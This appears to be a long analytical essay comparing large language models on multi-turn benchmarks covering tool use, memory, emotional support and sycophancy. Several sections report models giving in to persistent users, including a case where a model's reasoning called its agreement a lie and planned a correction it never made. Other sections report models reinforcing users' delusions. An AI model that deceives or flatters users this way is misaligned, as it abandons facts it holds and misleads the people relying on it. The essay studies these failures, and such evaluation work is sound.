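Luna, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.8 score within half a point of one another on the task but up to 18 points apart on conversation. Two habits in the transcripts explain the gap, and neither lowers the task score. GPT-5.2 said nothing to the caller on 2,672 of its 2,765 tool calls, while Electron was silent on about one in ten. GPT-5.2 also hung up without a word on 460 of the 461 calls it ended itself. Qwen3.8 wrote mostly in Latin letters in 43 of 60 Hindi conversations, and a Hindi speech program can't read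 those properly.

The gap also varies by language. Luna and Qwen3.8 differ by 0.3 points in English and 17 in Tamil, so a company that tested them only in English would have judged them about equal. The Tamil scenarios involve different agents and tasks, so language may not be the only reason for the larger gap.

Chance can't explain the overall gap. Each overall score has a 95% interval about 5 points wide, so the scores of six equally good models would typically span about 3 points. When Mishra and colleagues compared neighbouring models on the scenarios that both had completed, every difference was clearly above zero. These intervals do not cover variation in the simulated caller or the judges, and nobody has yet compared the judges with human raters. The researchers did check that planted faults, such as a model's false claim of success, lowered the corresponding part of the score. They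 also turned off the models' reasoning where they could, so the same models might score differently in products that leave it on.

The models also rank differently on some measures than they do overall. GPT-5.6 Sol is first overall but fifth on tool actions, and among the top six models, tool-action rank barely correlates with overall rank (ρ = 0.14). On conversation scores, all seven models are in the same order as they are overall.

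### Tasks that are easy in one message

The strong models differed so little at choosing tools because they are all good at it, even in a long call. Weaker models can differ a great deal, as Myung (2026) found with nine older or smaller models in *Quantifying Conversational Reliability of Large Language Models under Multi-Turn Interaction*. Each of three tasks had single-turn and multi-turn versions, with about 100 dialogues in each.

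In the tool task, the model has to pick the right tool from a list of six. In the multi-turn version, the user keeps switching topics. In the instruction task, the user asks for answers of at most five sentences, chats about other things, then asks for something that invites a long reply, such as the whole history of the Byzantine Empire. In the reservation task, the model has to report the final date, time and number of people after the user has changed the booking or mentioned someone else's.

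| Task | Single-turn scores | Spread | Multi-turn scores | Spread | Average spread of nine equally good models (multi-turn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | 99 to 100 | 1 | 37 to 99 | 62 | 13 |
| Keeping answers short | 27 to 96 | 69 | 11 to 89 | 78 | 14 |
| Recording a reservation | 92 to 100 | 8 | 79 to 89 | 10 | 10 |

The single-turn tool task doesn't usefully distinguish these models, but the multi-turn version separates them by 62 points. On the instruction task, the overall spread barely changes, but the gap between some pairs of models grows much larger. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini scored 96 and 93 when the rule and the question came together, and 89 and 24 when a conversation came between them. Multi-turn tasks do not always reveal a difference between models. On the reservation task, every model did worse in conversation, but the 10-point spread is what chance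 alone would produce.

Averaging the three multi-turn tasks would again hide the models' different strengths. Gemma 3 12B would score 70 and Qwen3 32B 63. Gemma chose the right tool 98% of the time, compared with 47% for Qwen, while Qwen kept its answers short 54% of the time, compared with 33% for Gemma.

*TIER* (2026) reports a similar contrast between models trained by the same method on three different datasets. Their scores were within a few points of one another on the single-turn parts of a standard tool-use test, but on the multi-turn part one scored 39.1 and the others 24.1 and 21.2, even though the training covered only single-turn tasks. *TIER* traces the gap partly to flaws in the dataset behind one of the lower scores, whose examples often didn't match the tools' specifications. These flaws made models trained on it too rigid when a tool needed unfamiliar values, a problem that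 did not show up in single calls.

### Six skills in conversations of up to 76 turns

The conversations in these tests are mostly short. Ye and colleagues wrote 209 tasks in Chinese that run for 12 to 76 turns and tested 22 configurations on them, three times each. Some configurations are the same model with and without thinking. The tasks cover six skills, which they based on failures in real conversations with a large Chinese chatbot. Each skill has 34 or 35 tasks, and most tasks give partial credit.

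| Skill | What the model must do | Spread, all 22 | Spread, top seven overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint memory | Apply a fact that the user mentioned once in passing | 52.0 | 22.3 |
| Precise execution | Follow dozens of rules, some of them revised | 29.0 | 11.5 |
| Constraint synthesis | Use the latest value of everything the user has changed | 70.4 | 36.2 |
| Object localization | Pick out the items that meet a complicated condition | 50.8 | 7.5 |
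| Action suppression | Hold back until formal conditions are met | 15.0 | 5.4 |
| Reference resolution | Work out what "it" refers to many turns earlier | 57.2 | 28.1 |
| Overall | | 38.3 | 6.4 |

In one constraint memory task, the user complains about cat hair in the second message, then asks for flower recommendations in the 45th and mentions lilies, which are deadly to cats. In a synthesis task, a monthly price changes from 99 to 79 to 129 and back to 99, and the model has to calculate the annual price from the final figure.

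The best seven models score similarly overall, between 70.8 and 77.2, but their scores on constraint synthesis span 36 points. If the 35 tasks were pass or fail, the scores of seven equally good models would span about 22 points on average by chance. The real chance spread is probably smaller, because the tasks give partial credit and every model gets the same ones. This makes the synthesis gap hard to attribute to chance, and the 28-point gap on reference resolution probably isn't chance either. The 22-point gap on constraint memory is less certain, and the gaps on the other three skills could easily be chance.

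The models' order changes as well. Gemini 3.1 Pro is fifth overall and second on both constraint memory and reference resolution, but 19th of 22 on constraint synthesis. Ye and colleagues found that it reused outdated values from its own earlier replies. In a follow-up experiment, they deleted the text of the models' earlier replies and kept the user's messages. Gemini 3.1 Pro's synthesis score rose from 50.1 to 73.9, but its constraint memory score fell from 78.6 to 69.0. Good replies can help a model remember, for instance by turning a remark about cat hair into an explicit rule about pet-safe plants. A model's earlier replies help with some tasks and hurt with others, as in the experiments that erased replies from sharded conversations.

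Across all 22 configurations, correlations between the skills range from 0.47 to 0.90. Constraint synthesis correlates at only 0.47 to 0.64 with constraint memory, precise execution, action suppression and reference resolution. All four values are below 0.68, Epoch AI's median correlation for pairs of benchmarks in different categories. So a model's score for remembering what the user said can predict how it handles the user's changes less well than a coding score predicts a mathematics score.

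Noise may account for part of this, since a skill measured with 35 tasks can't correlate perfectly with anything. Noise is less of a concern for constraint synthesis, where scores span 70 points, or 43 without Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which scored 19.6. It is a serious concern for action suppression, where the 22 scores span only 15 points. Chance alone could produce that spread, and a ranking that is mostly chance would correlate weakly with any other. Ye and colleagues interpret the moderate correlations for action suppression as a sign that the tendency to act too soon is distinct from the other skills, but noise could also explain them.

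If the six skills were unrelated, the top seven models' spreads on each skill would put their overall scores about 9 points apart. Their overall scores are actually 6.4 points apart, so a model in this group that is strong in one skill tends to be weaker in another. This is partly a selection effect, because a model that was better at everything would have a higher total. Any group of models with similar totals, including a buyer's shortlist, will show the same pattern.

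The choice of tasks also widens the gaps between models. Ye and colleagues kept 209 of 1,340 candidate tasks, partly because those tasks separated models well. Everyday conversations would probably show smaller differences.

### Grouping tasks by which models fail them

Ye and colleagues defined their skills before testing, whereas Saban (2026) grouped tasks afterwards. In *FailureScope*, Saban ran five models on 363 multi-turn tasks, five times each, and clustered tasks that had similar patterns of failure across the models. About a quarter of the tasks fitted no cluster. These are the failure rates for the rest, in percent.

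| Tasks in cluster | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek V3.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 162 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 42 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 21 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 99 | 0 |
| 21 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 77 | 100 |
| 11 | 85 | 70 | 100 | 98 | 100 |
| 10 | 97 | 97 | 0 | 88 | 88 |

More than half of the tasks, 204 of 363, are in clusters where every model passes or every model fails. These tasks count towards each model's score but can't separate the models. Most of the 162 that every model fails are among the longest conversations in the set, so a test of only such conversations could show no difference between these five models.

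GPT-5.4 alone failed 21 tasks, which Saban attributes to a probable fault in the testing software. Without those tasks, the five models fail similar shares of the clustered tasks, between 79% and 82%, but DeepSeek passed all ten tasks in the last cluster, while the others failed nearly all of them.

This is weaker evidence than a gap on a skill chosen in advance. The method groups tasks that the same models fail, so it will produce clusters with large differences between models even if some of those differences are due to chance. Saban treats the DeepSeek cluster as a hypothesis to test on more tasks, which seems right, but presents Sonnet's advantage on the 11-task cluster as a real signal because the confidence intervals do not overlap. The intervals do overlap, since Sonnet's runs from 40.0% to 91.5% and the interval for a model that failed all 11 tasks runs from 74.1% to 100%.

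### One request or the whole dialogue

With enough dialogues, chance matters much less. *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) tested nine models on 2,620 problems, each with three requests. In one problem, the user asks when "a big game" is coming up and reveals only when asked that it is a Lakers game in October. After the model answers, a simulated user asks two follow-up questions based on the conversation so far. An LLM judge decides whether the model fully met each request, and five separate ratings form a dialogue quality score.

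| Model | Single requests met (%) | All three met (%) | First request met (%) | Last request met (%) | Dialogue quality (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.6 | 39.8 | 74.7 | 68.6 | 0.809 |
| GLM-5.2 | 67.9 | 37.7 | 74.1 | 64.8 | 0.685 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 67.5 | 36.4 | 73.5 | 63.5 | 0.759 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 64.5 | 33.9 | 67.7 | 62.0 | 0.740 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 61.0 | 29.0 | 65.8 | 60.1 | 0.709 |
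| Qwen3.5 397B | 60.9 | 29.3 | 67.6 | 57.5 | 0.683 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57.0 | 25.1 | 65.2 | 50.3 | 0.646 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 56.3 | 26.0 | 57.6 | 55.5 | 0.817 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 55.2 | 24.9 | 65.2 | 49.0 | 0.693 |

The models met between 55% and 70% of single requests, but each met all three requests in fewer than 40% of dialogues. The two measures rank the models almost identically (ρ = 0.97), and the spread is about the same on both, at 14.4 and 14.9 points. If the nine models were equally good, their scores would spread over less than 3 points on either measure. The relative gap is larger for whole dialogues. Opus 4.8 met 26% more single requests than GPT-OSS and completed 60% more dialogues.

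Opus 4.8 completes 39.8% of dialogues, more than the 34% (0.696 cubed) expected if success on each request were independent. Its successes cluster in the same dialogues, either because some problems are easier throughout or because a good start helps with later requests.

Scores on the first request also predict the models' order on the last request well (ρ = 0.93), but not the distances between them. Qwen3.6 27B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS are within a point of one another on the first request but spread over 11 points on the last. Some of that gap comes from the way the test works. In 56% of its dialogues, GPT-OSS gave an answer without calling the tool that marks a request as finished. The judge also doesn't receive the data that the model looked up for earlier requests when it grades a follow-up, so it may wrongly reject a correct answer that relies on that data.

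The quality score ranks the models very differently. Its correlation with success on single requests is only 0.23, although with nine models the true value could be anywhere from clearly negative to strongly positive. GPT-5.4 mini has the best quality score and the second-worst success rate. It makes the fewest tool calls per dialogue, so it rates highly for efficiency. On one problem it scored 0.925 for quality while failing all three requests. Someone choosing by dialogue quality would pick it over Opus 4.8, which completes one and a half times as many dialogues.

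## Sycophancy, drift and emotional support in extended conversations

A model can have every ability that an index measures and still be a poor adviser, because it may not use correct information it has when the user wants to hear something else. Researchers call this sycophancy, where a model agrees with false claims, praises weak work or slants its advice towards what the user already believes. In an example from *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a user insisted to DeepSeek V4 Pro that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors in the road. The model correctly explained that they detect metal and maintained this on the ninth turn, but agreed with the user on the twelfth. In its written reasoning, it described this agreement as a lie and planned to add a correction, but its reply did not include one.

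A quiz question about traffic lights would have recorded only the correct first answer, and the Artificial Analysis index doesn't include a user who disputes the model's answers.

### How long models hold a correct position

*Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) introduced SYCON-Bench, an early attempt to measure sycophancy over several turns. The benchmark has 500 prompts of five turns each, covering debates, stereotypes and questions with false assumptions. Its two measures are Turn of Flip, the turn on which the model first abandons its position, and Number of Flips, how often it changes sides.

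Tang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 play a persistent, mistaken user who responds to what the model has just written, unlike the users in SYCON-Bench, who follow fixed scripts. The simulated user sends a new one-sentence challenge each turn, for up to 25 turns. The test includes 100 questions that rest on a false claim and 100 requests for advice that rest on a stereotype. The conversation ends early if the model "collapses", meaning it asserts the false claim or stereotype as a general truth in its own voice. Under this strict definition, a reply that told a traveller to act as if everyone in a country were out to get them did not count as a collapse, because it didn't state the stereotype outright.

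The table shows the percentage of conversations in which four commercial models had collapsed by a given turn. For turn 1, it shows how often they failed to state the correct position.

| Model | False facts, turn 1 | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 25 | Stereotypes, turn 1 | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 51 | 93 | 97 | 0 | 41 | 54 | 62 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 | 50 | 76 | 92 | 0 | 30 | 46 | 55 |
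| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3 | 42 | 62 | 74 | 0 | 9 | 15 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2 | 25 | 45 | 65 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Spread | 6 | 26 | 48 | 32 | 0 | 41 | 44 | 42 |

The four models are nearly indistinguishable on the first turn. The spread between their scores on the false facts is 6 points, and four equally good models would show a spread of about 4 by chance. By turn 10 the spread is 48 points, compared with about 10 expected by chance. It then shrinks, as gaps in accuracy do over very many turns, because most conversations with the weaker models have already collapsed.

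The models ranked in the same order at turns 5, 10 and 25 on both sets of questions, so five turns were enough to rank them. However, testing for only five turns would have missed some later behavior, because GPT-5.6 Terra never endorsed a stereotype within five turns but had done so in a fifth of the conversations by turn 25.

Despite this poor result, Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good with users who change their minds. In the experiment by Tack and colleagues, it lost only 3 points on database queries after six changes, the smallest loss among the nine models. A strong tendency to follow the latest message could explain both results, but this is only a guess based on one model.

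The collapse rates depend heavily on the simulated user. DeepSeek V4 Pro collapsed on 50% of the false facts within five turns when Sonnet 5 played the user and could choose from 24 kinds of argument, on 33% when it had only four, and on 20% with SYCON-Bench's fixed scripts. The 30-point difference between the highest and lowest rates is larger than the spread between the four models at turn 5, so collapse rates from different benchmarks can't be compared. Sonnet 5 was also the judge and could have favoured its own replies, although a human who checked 100 of its verdicts agreed with 88.

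### Giving way with the right answer in view

A model that gives in may have lost track of the facts, as models do when a task arrives in pieces. To test this, Tang and colleagues had another model read the reasoning written on the turn when each collapse occurred. Among the collapses on false facts that they could check, the reasoning still contained the correct fact in 83% of cases for each of DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and in half for Sonnet 5. On stereotypes, the figures for the three models ranged from 65% to 87%.

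Tang and colleagues conclude that the models choose to please the user. This goes somewhat further than the evidence, because written reasoning is not a complete record of how a model arrives at a reply. But forgetting can't be the main explanation when the model has just written down the correct fact. Reminding the model of earlier information would therefore probably help less here than in the sharding experiment, where it recovered about half of the loss.

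Training a model to reason doesn't necessarily make it firmer either. The small open model Olmo 3 7B has one version trained to follow instructions and another trained to reason before answering. The instruction-following version collapsed on 90% of the false facts and the reasoning version on 88%. On stereotypes, the reasoning version did worse, collapsing on 62% compared with 44%. Both versions were given only the ten most recent turns, so their results aren't comparable with those of the commercial models.

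Every commercial model resisted stereotypes better than false facts. Tang and colleagues suggest this is because developers train models to reject stereotypes but don't train them in the same way to defend ordinary facts against someone who keeps arguing. They didn't test this explanation, but it fits the results. If it is right, a model's firmness depends on what its developer trained for as well as on its general ability.

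### Firmness at the expense of warmth

*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested more ordinary pressure than a 25-turn argument about traffic lights, in conversations where the user sends five messages. Suppose a team lead is annoyed that a colleague missed a deadline, believes it was deliberate and wants help with a complaint. With no evidence of intent, the model shouldn't write that the colleague did it on purpose, even if the user says "I need you to take my side". If the user then produces a message in which the colleague admits it was deliberate, the model should accept that.

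An LLM judge scored 390 conversations for sycophancy and another 110 for whether the model acknowledged what the user had shared, such as the team lead's frustration. The researchers ran each model with an ordinary system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to the model) and with one in which they told it to put accuracy first. The table shows the percentage of conversations in which the model failed.

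| Model | Sycophantic, ordinary prompt | Unsupportive, ordinary prompt | Sycophantic, accuracy prompt | Unsupportive, accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 26.2 | 26.4 | 0.8 | 40.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27.4 | 0.9 | 3.1 | 15.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 42.3 | 5.5 | 7.4 | 10.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49.2 | 1.8 | 7.3 | 12.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53.8 | 0.9 | 7.2 | 25.5 |
| GLM 5.3 | 55.1 | 5.5 | 16.2 | 8.2 |
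| Kimi K3 | 59.7 | 4.5 | 22.3 | 9.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.4 | 5.5 | 7.4 | 41.8 |

With the ordinary prompt, the eight models' sycophancy rates span 38 points. If the models were equally good, chance would produce a span of about 7 points. Grok 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra have similar sycophancy rates, but Grok ignored or misrepresented what users had shared far more often.

The prompt can affect sycophancy more than the choice of model does. The accuracy prompt cut Gemini 3.8 Flash's sycophancy rate by 57 points, more than the gap between the best and worst models, and moved it from last place to within a fraction of a point of Claude Fable 5.1. It also made Gemini the least supportive model. A third prompt, which asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth, avoided most of this loss of support. Under that prompt, Gemini was sycophantic in 24.9% of conversations and unsupportive in 0.9%.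 Pulipaka and colleagues wrote the third prompt with their own scoring rules in mind, so it may work less well outside their tests.

A single sentence of undeserved praise can count as a failure in this test, and about two thirds of the sycophantic conversations with the ordinary prompt got the mildest failing score. The models compare differently when only the most serious failures are counted. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra each had 12 of these, while GPT-5.6 Sol had 50.

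The judge also quoted the sentence that showed each failure most clearly. Only 6% of these sentences came from the first reply, and the share rose with every reply, reaching 31% in the fifth. A test of single replies would therefore have missed most of the failures, though somewhat fewer than 94%, because the clearest example of a failure isn't always the first.

Sycophancy also varied with the subject of the conversation. Averaged over the eight models, the rate was 57% in conversations about family and friends and 30% in those about science and technology. Code and science make up half of the Artificial Analysis index, so a reader might overestimate how firm a model that does well on those subjects will be in personal conversations.

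Tests that simply count changes of position can penalize a model for changing its position when it should. Pulipaka and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna on 55 conversations in which the user brings valid new evidence partway through. SYCON-Bench's method counted a flip in 25 of them, but the researchers' own judge found 14 of those acceptable. It also flagged 9 of the 30 conversations without a flip, because the model had accommodated the user without changing sides. SYCON-Bench was not built for such conversations, but the comparison suggests that a stubborn model could do well on it. In the main experiment, no model failed by refusing to accept good evidence.

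### Similar risk scores, different habits

Models can also drift without pressure from the user. Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour*, examined whether models do the thinking for people in distress. A counsellor normally helps clients reach their own decisions. A model that gives people solutions and interprets their feelings for them may encourage dependence, even if each reply is safe and kind.

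Five models replied to client messages from real counselling sessions, and trained clinical reviewers rated the replies on ten kinds of behaviour and five warning signs. The multi-turn part used 72 conversations of ten turns each. The overall risk scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged only from 0.48 to 0.57. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick had almost the same score, but for different reasons.

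| Risk score over ten turns | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| Asking closed instead of open questions | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Trying to fix the problem | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Making recommendations | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| Being directive instead of tentative | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Overall | 0.48 | 0.49 |

The five models' scores for closed questions span 0.58, more than six times the spread of their overall scores. On this measure, Sonnet is clearly better than Llama for someone who wants a model that encourages people to open up, but the overall scores don't show this.

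All five models asked more closed questions as the conversations went on. From the first turn to the tenth, the risk score for this rose by between 0.20 (Sonnet) and 0.32 (GPT-5.3). Other habits changed in different directions, with Gemini 2.5 Flash making more recommendations over time and Qwen3.5 making fewer. Some of this may come from the clients, whose messages also change during a session, and an open question that suits the start may not suit the end. Badawi and colleagues measured only the replies, so their results don't show that anyone became more dependent.

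### CompanionBench: support and disclosure over 20 turns

Emotional support is hard to grade partly because a warm reply can be useless. Liu, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *CompanionBench*, tried to distinguish warmth from usefulness by building simulated users who open up only if the model responds well. One is getting married next year and is terrified. She withdraws if the model cheerfully calls this normal and asks whether she has talked to her fiancé, but tells it more if it recognises that she is afraid of giving up her say in her own life. The model never sees the rules that govern what she reveals.

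The researchers tested 28 models, with reasoning turned off, on 500 such characters in both English and Chinese. Each conversation lasted 20 turns. Three LLM judges rated ten capabilities, such as recognising emotions and challenging the user with care, and a separate record tracked how deeply the user confided and whether the model had earned that trust.

Overall capability ratings in English range from 4.28 to 8.27 out of 10, but the top 14 models are within half a point of each other. Scores vary much more on some components of the rating than on others. They range from 3.08 to 8.6 on "holding ambiguity", which means staying with someone's uncertainty instead of rushing to solve it, but even the weakest model scored 7.56 on boundaries and safety. Three models designed for role-play came 24th, 26th and last in English, which suggests that playing a companion convincingly is a different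 skill from supporting someone.

Liu and colleagues also record penalties for harmful habits, such as promising too much or offering empty encouragement, but they report these separately and rank models by their ratings before penalties. The ranking therefore doesn't show that Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly capable model, lost almost a third of its score to penalties, falling from 0.780 to 0.548 on a scale from 0 to 1. The lowest-scoring model fell from 0.395 to 0.017. Lower-ranked models generally had more penalties, so including the penalties would probably change the gaps between models more than the order.

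The capability rating and the depth of the user's disclosure correlated at only 0.25. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that fluent support and earned trust differ, but the depth measure may be too coarse to show a relationship. It has three levels, and every model averaged close to the middle one. In Chinese, GPT-5.4 made a trust-earning move on 57% of its turns and GPT-4o on only 10%, yet users confided about equally deeply in both. The share of trust-earning moves, which varies much more between models than depth does, correlated with the capability rating at 0.94.

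The judges' ratings were highly repeatable, with a rank correlation of at least 0.95 between two rounds of judging in each language. Liu and colleagues haven't yet compared them with human counsellors' ratings.

### AttuneBench: reading real conversations

*AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) is based on conversations with real people instead of simulated ones. Eleven participants had 200 conversations with various older models on subjects such as money, family and religion. After each conversation, they recorded how they had felt at each turn, what the model had done and what they would have preferred. They also compared the original reply with an alternative and with one they had written themselves.

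The researchers then gave the conversations to 11 newer models, one turn at a time. Each model wrote its own reply, guessed the participant's emotions, answered questions about what the original reply had done, and predicted which of the three replies the participant liked best. The models were therefore mostly reading someone else's conversation, and unlike in CompanionBench, their own replies did not affect later turns.

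These are the scores on AttuneBench's *Leaderboard*, with the composite out of 100 and the other columns in percent.

| Model | Composite | Predicting the preferred reply | Describing the reply | Rating the conversation | Quality of own reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.3 | 63.7 | 84.4 | 76.3 | 84.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 53.7 | 53.8 | 85.4 | 81.3 | 82.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 53.6 | 64.6 | 84.3 | 73.7 | 83.3 |
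| MiMo v2 Pro | 53.6 | 59.8 | 84.9 | 77.3 | 78.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52.9 | 50.3 | 85.9 | 80.9 | 81.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52.8 | 56.0 | 83.2 | 79.8 | 80.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 52.2 | 45.0 | 85.9 | 81.6 | 69.1 |
| Mistral Large | 51.8 | 51.7 | 86.2 | 81.4 | 79.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.3 | 51.2 | 84.1 | 69.8 | 81.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.2 | 47.0 | 83.9 | 79.2 | 80.7 |
| Grok 4 | 50.1 | 46.1 | 83.6 | 79.7 | 79.5 |
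| Spread | 4.2 | 19.6 | 3.0 | 11.8 | 15.3 |

Composite scores span only 4.2 points because the models' strengths and weaknesses cancel out. Claude Opus 4.7 is the best model at predicting which reply a participant preferred but among the worst at rating the conversation as the participant did. Three of the 11 models predicted preferred replies less accurately than random guessing, which would score 50%.

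Three of these models also have scores on an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis index. GPT-5.5 scored 60, and Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 57. On the AttuneBench composite, the three are within a point of one another. But Opus predicted the preferred reply 64.6% of the time, while Gemini, which had the same index score, performed at chance.

Longer conversations made no reliable difference to the composite score. Lubrano and colleagues compared the 162 conversations of five or six turns with the 38 of seven to 11, and no model's average differed by more than 1.3 points between the two groups. This supports using the overall score, since it gives no sign that longer conversations need a separate ranking. The evidence is limited, though, because there were few long conversations and the longest had only 11 turns.

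Within conversations, the models' accuracy in describing what a reply had done fell from 86.6% in the first third to 83.2% in the last third. Nine of the 11 models showed the drop, although it was too small to be reliable for any one of them. Accuracy in reading emotions was highest in the middle. The composite score could remain stable despite the drop in describing replies because that ability makes up only about a sixth of it, so a 3.4-point drop would lower the composite by less than 0.6 points.

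CompanionBench and AttuneBench have four models in common but rank them differently. GPT-5.4 is third of 28 on CompanionBench in English, well ahead of Claude Haiku 4.5, but tenth of 11 on AttuneBench's composite, behind Haiku. The rankings are more alike when AttuneBench scores the models' own replies. Both then put GPT-5.5 first and Haiku last of the four, though GPT-5.4 and Haiku are almost tied on AttuneBench. Much of the disagreement may therefore arise because supporting someone is a different skill from analysing someone else's support. Whatever the cause, "emotional intelligence" is too broad a label to choose a model by.

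### Delusions, and the model inside a product

Agreement is most dangerous when the user is losing touch with reality. Spiral-Bench, by the AI researcher Sam Paech, measures whether models encourage delusional thinking. The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking* describes how each model has 30 conversations of 20 turns with another model, Kimi-K2, which plays a trusting, easily influenced user. The user may pursue a conspiracy theory or a wild idea, and the model can steer the conversation back to reality or join in. Among the models of 2025, GPT-5 had a safety score of 87 and DeepSeek-R1 had 22.4. Gaps that large are rare on general indexes, at least between models people would consider for the same job.

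*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether results of this kind apply to the chatbots people use. Researchers normally access a model through an API, an interface for software, while most people use a website or app that adds its own instructions and safeguards. The study found large differences in behaviour between the two. In the chat interface, ChatGPT-5 was less sycophantic and reinforced delusions less than ChatGPT-4o, but it still showed both behaviours to a substantial degree.

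Two other findings in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* limit what any single score can show. Conversations with almost the same average level of a behaviour often developed very differently from turn to turn. A model that mildly encourages a delusion throughout could get the same average as one that starts sensibly and ends by encouraging it strongly, though the second is arguably worse. The researchers also tested the same API endpoint twice, two months apart, and the model's behaviour had reversed, so a score can be out of date even when the model's name hasn't changed.

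In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long exchanges. But for the system card of GPT-5.5 Instant, a document on the model's safety, it tested the model without the additional safeguards that surround it in use. This is sensible, since OpenAI wants the model itself to behave well even if those safeguards fail. However, the results can't show how well the complete product behaves late in a long conversation, or whether it behaves better than a competitor's.

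## Tests that run for dozens or hundreds of turns

Most multi-turn tests are much shorter than the conversations people have over a day's work. *MARS-Bench* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives average lengths of one to two turns for MT-Bench, three for the similar MT-Bench-101 and five for MultiChallenge. ToolTurns has three requests per dialogue, and the longest conversation in AttuneBench has 11 turns. The 25-turn arguments about traffic lights and the 76-turn tasks in Hy-MultiTurn are unusually long. Small gaps between models can grow a great deal over 50 turns if errors compound, so a five-turn test leaves much unknown about how models differ in long conversations.

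Many longer tests don't put the model in a long conversation. Some give it a finished transcript and one question to answer. Others have it use software on its own for thousands of steps.

### Questions about old chats

LongMemEval has 500 questions, each with its own history of chats between a user and an assistant. The model has to find a detail, combine details from several chats, work out when things happened, use an updated fact instead of the old one, or say that the history doesn't contain the answer. According to *Back to Basics* (2026), the benchmark's smaller version averages 48 chats and 104,000 tokens per question, and the larger one averages 475 chats. *Field-Theoretic Memory for AI Agents* (2026) reports histories of more than 500 turns.

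LoCoMo, another common memory test, has ten long dialogues, each between two invented people and with about 27 sessions and 21,000 tokens. *ENGRAM* (2025) reports about 600 turns per dialogue and *Field-Theoretic Memory for AI Agents* reports 300. The counts probably differ because the public release is only a subset of the original collection. Each dialogue has roughly 200 questions, but the total of roughly 2,000 questions is much weaker evidence than 2,000 separate conversations would be, because the questions all come from the same ten dialogues.

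These benchmarks mostly compare memory systems, which are programs that store a chat history and pick out the parts a model needs. *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?* (2026) includes a baseline without such a system, in which the answering model reads the history itself. The baseline scored 22.2 on the smaller LongMemEval and 24.4 on BEAM-100K, a newer test with 20 conversations and 20 questions about each. So a model can accept a very long history and still make poor use of it. But the baseline uses only one answering model, and a stronger one might do far better. The comparison can't show whether a general index ranks models correctly on memory.

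Even as a test of memory systems, LoCoMo may be too easy. *Convomem Benchmark* (2025) cites a result in which simple file operations scored 74%, matching or beating elaborate memory systems. Newer benchmarks test more than recall. In *UTILMEM* (2026), the model has to write a long answer using hints scattered across several chats, with other chats on similar subjects included as distractions. *MemOps* (2026) tests whether a system detects when its memory should change, makes the change and then applies it. A user who has withdrawn a piece of information needs something close to this.

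A memory score, like a search score, measures a whole product, so a buyer who looks up only the model will not learn how well a particular chat app remembers last month's conversation.

### Thirty turns about a basketball game

In MARS-Bench, the model has to reply throughout a long dialogue. Yang and colleagues took written commentary from 120 basketball and ice hockey games and fed it to the model a few minutes of play at a time, averaging 33 turns per game. The user asks for the current score, for an event from an earlier quarter, or for who would be leading if one player had not scored. In some games, the user interrupts with unrelated maths problems. In others, the model must follow formatting rules that apply only at certain turns. An LLM judge grades the answers against checklists drawn from the game records.

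The researchers tracked seven models' accuracy at retrieving earlier events as the games went on.

| Model | Turn 8 | Turn 16 | Turn 24 | Turn 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.5 | 87.2 | 88.8 | 81.6 |
| GPT-4.5 | 70.7 | 66.8 | 61.6 | 62.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 77.8 | 73.8 | 67.9 | 60.0 |
| o1 | 72.4 | 72.4 | 57.9 | 46.7 |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro, thinking | 63.4 | 65.3 | 49.4 | 35.2 |
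| DeepSeek V3 | 65.6 | 47.5 | 34.6 | 28.7 |
| GPT-4o | 55.1 | 27.1 | 21.9 | 12.8 |
| Spread | 32 | 60 | 67 | 69 |

The gap between the highest and lowest scores doubles between turns 8 and 16. Even if each score came from one right-or-wrong question in each of the category's 30 games, the highest and lowest of seven equally good models would typically be only about 25 points apart. The ranking changes much less, with a rank correlation (ρ) of 0.86 between turns 8 and 32. The best and worst models would have been the same in an eight-turn test, but GPT-4o would have wrongly looked like a usable second choice for long sessions.

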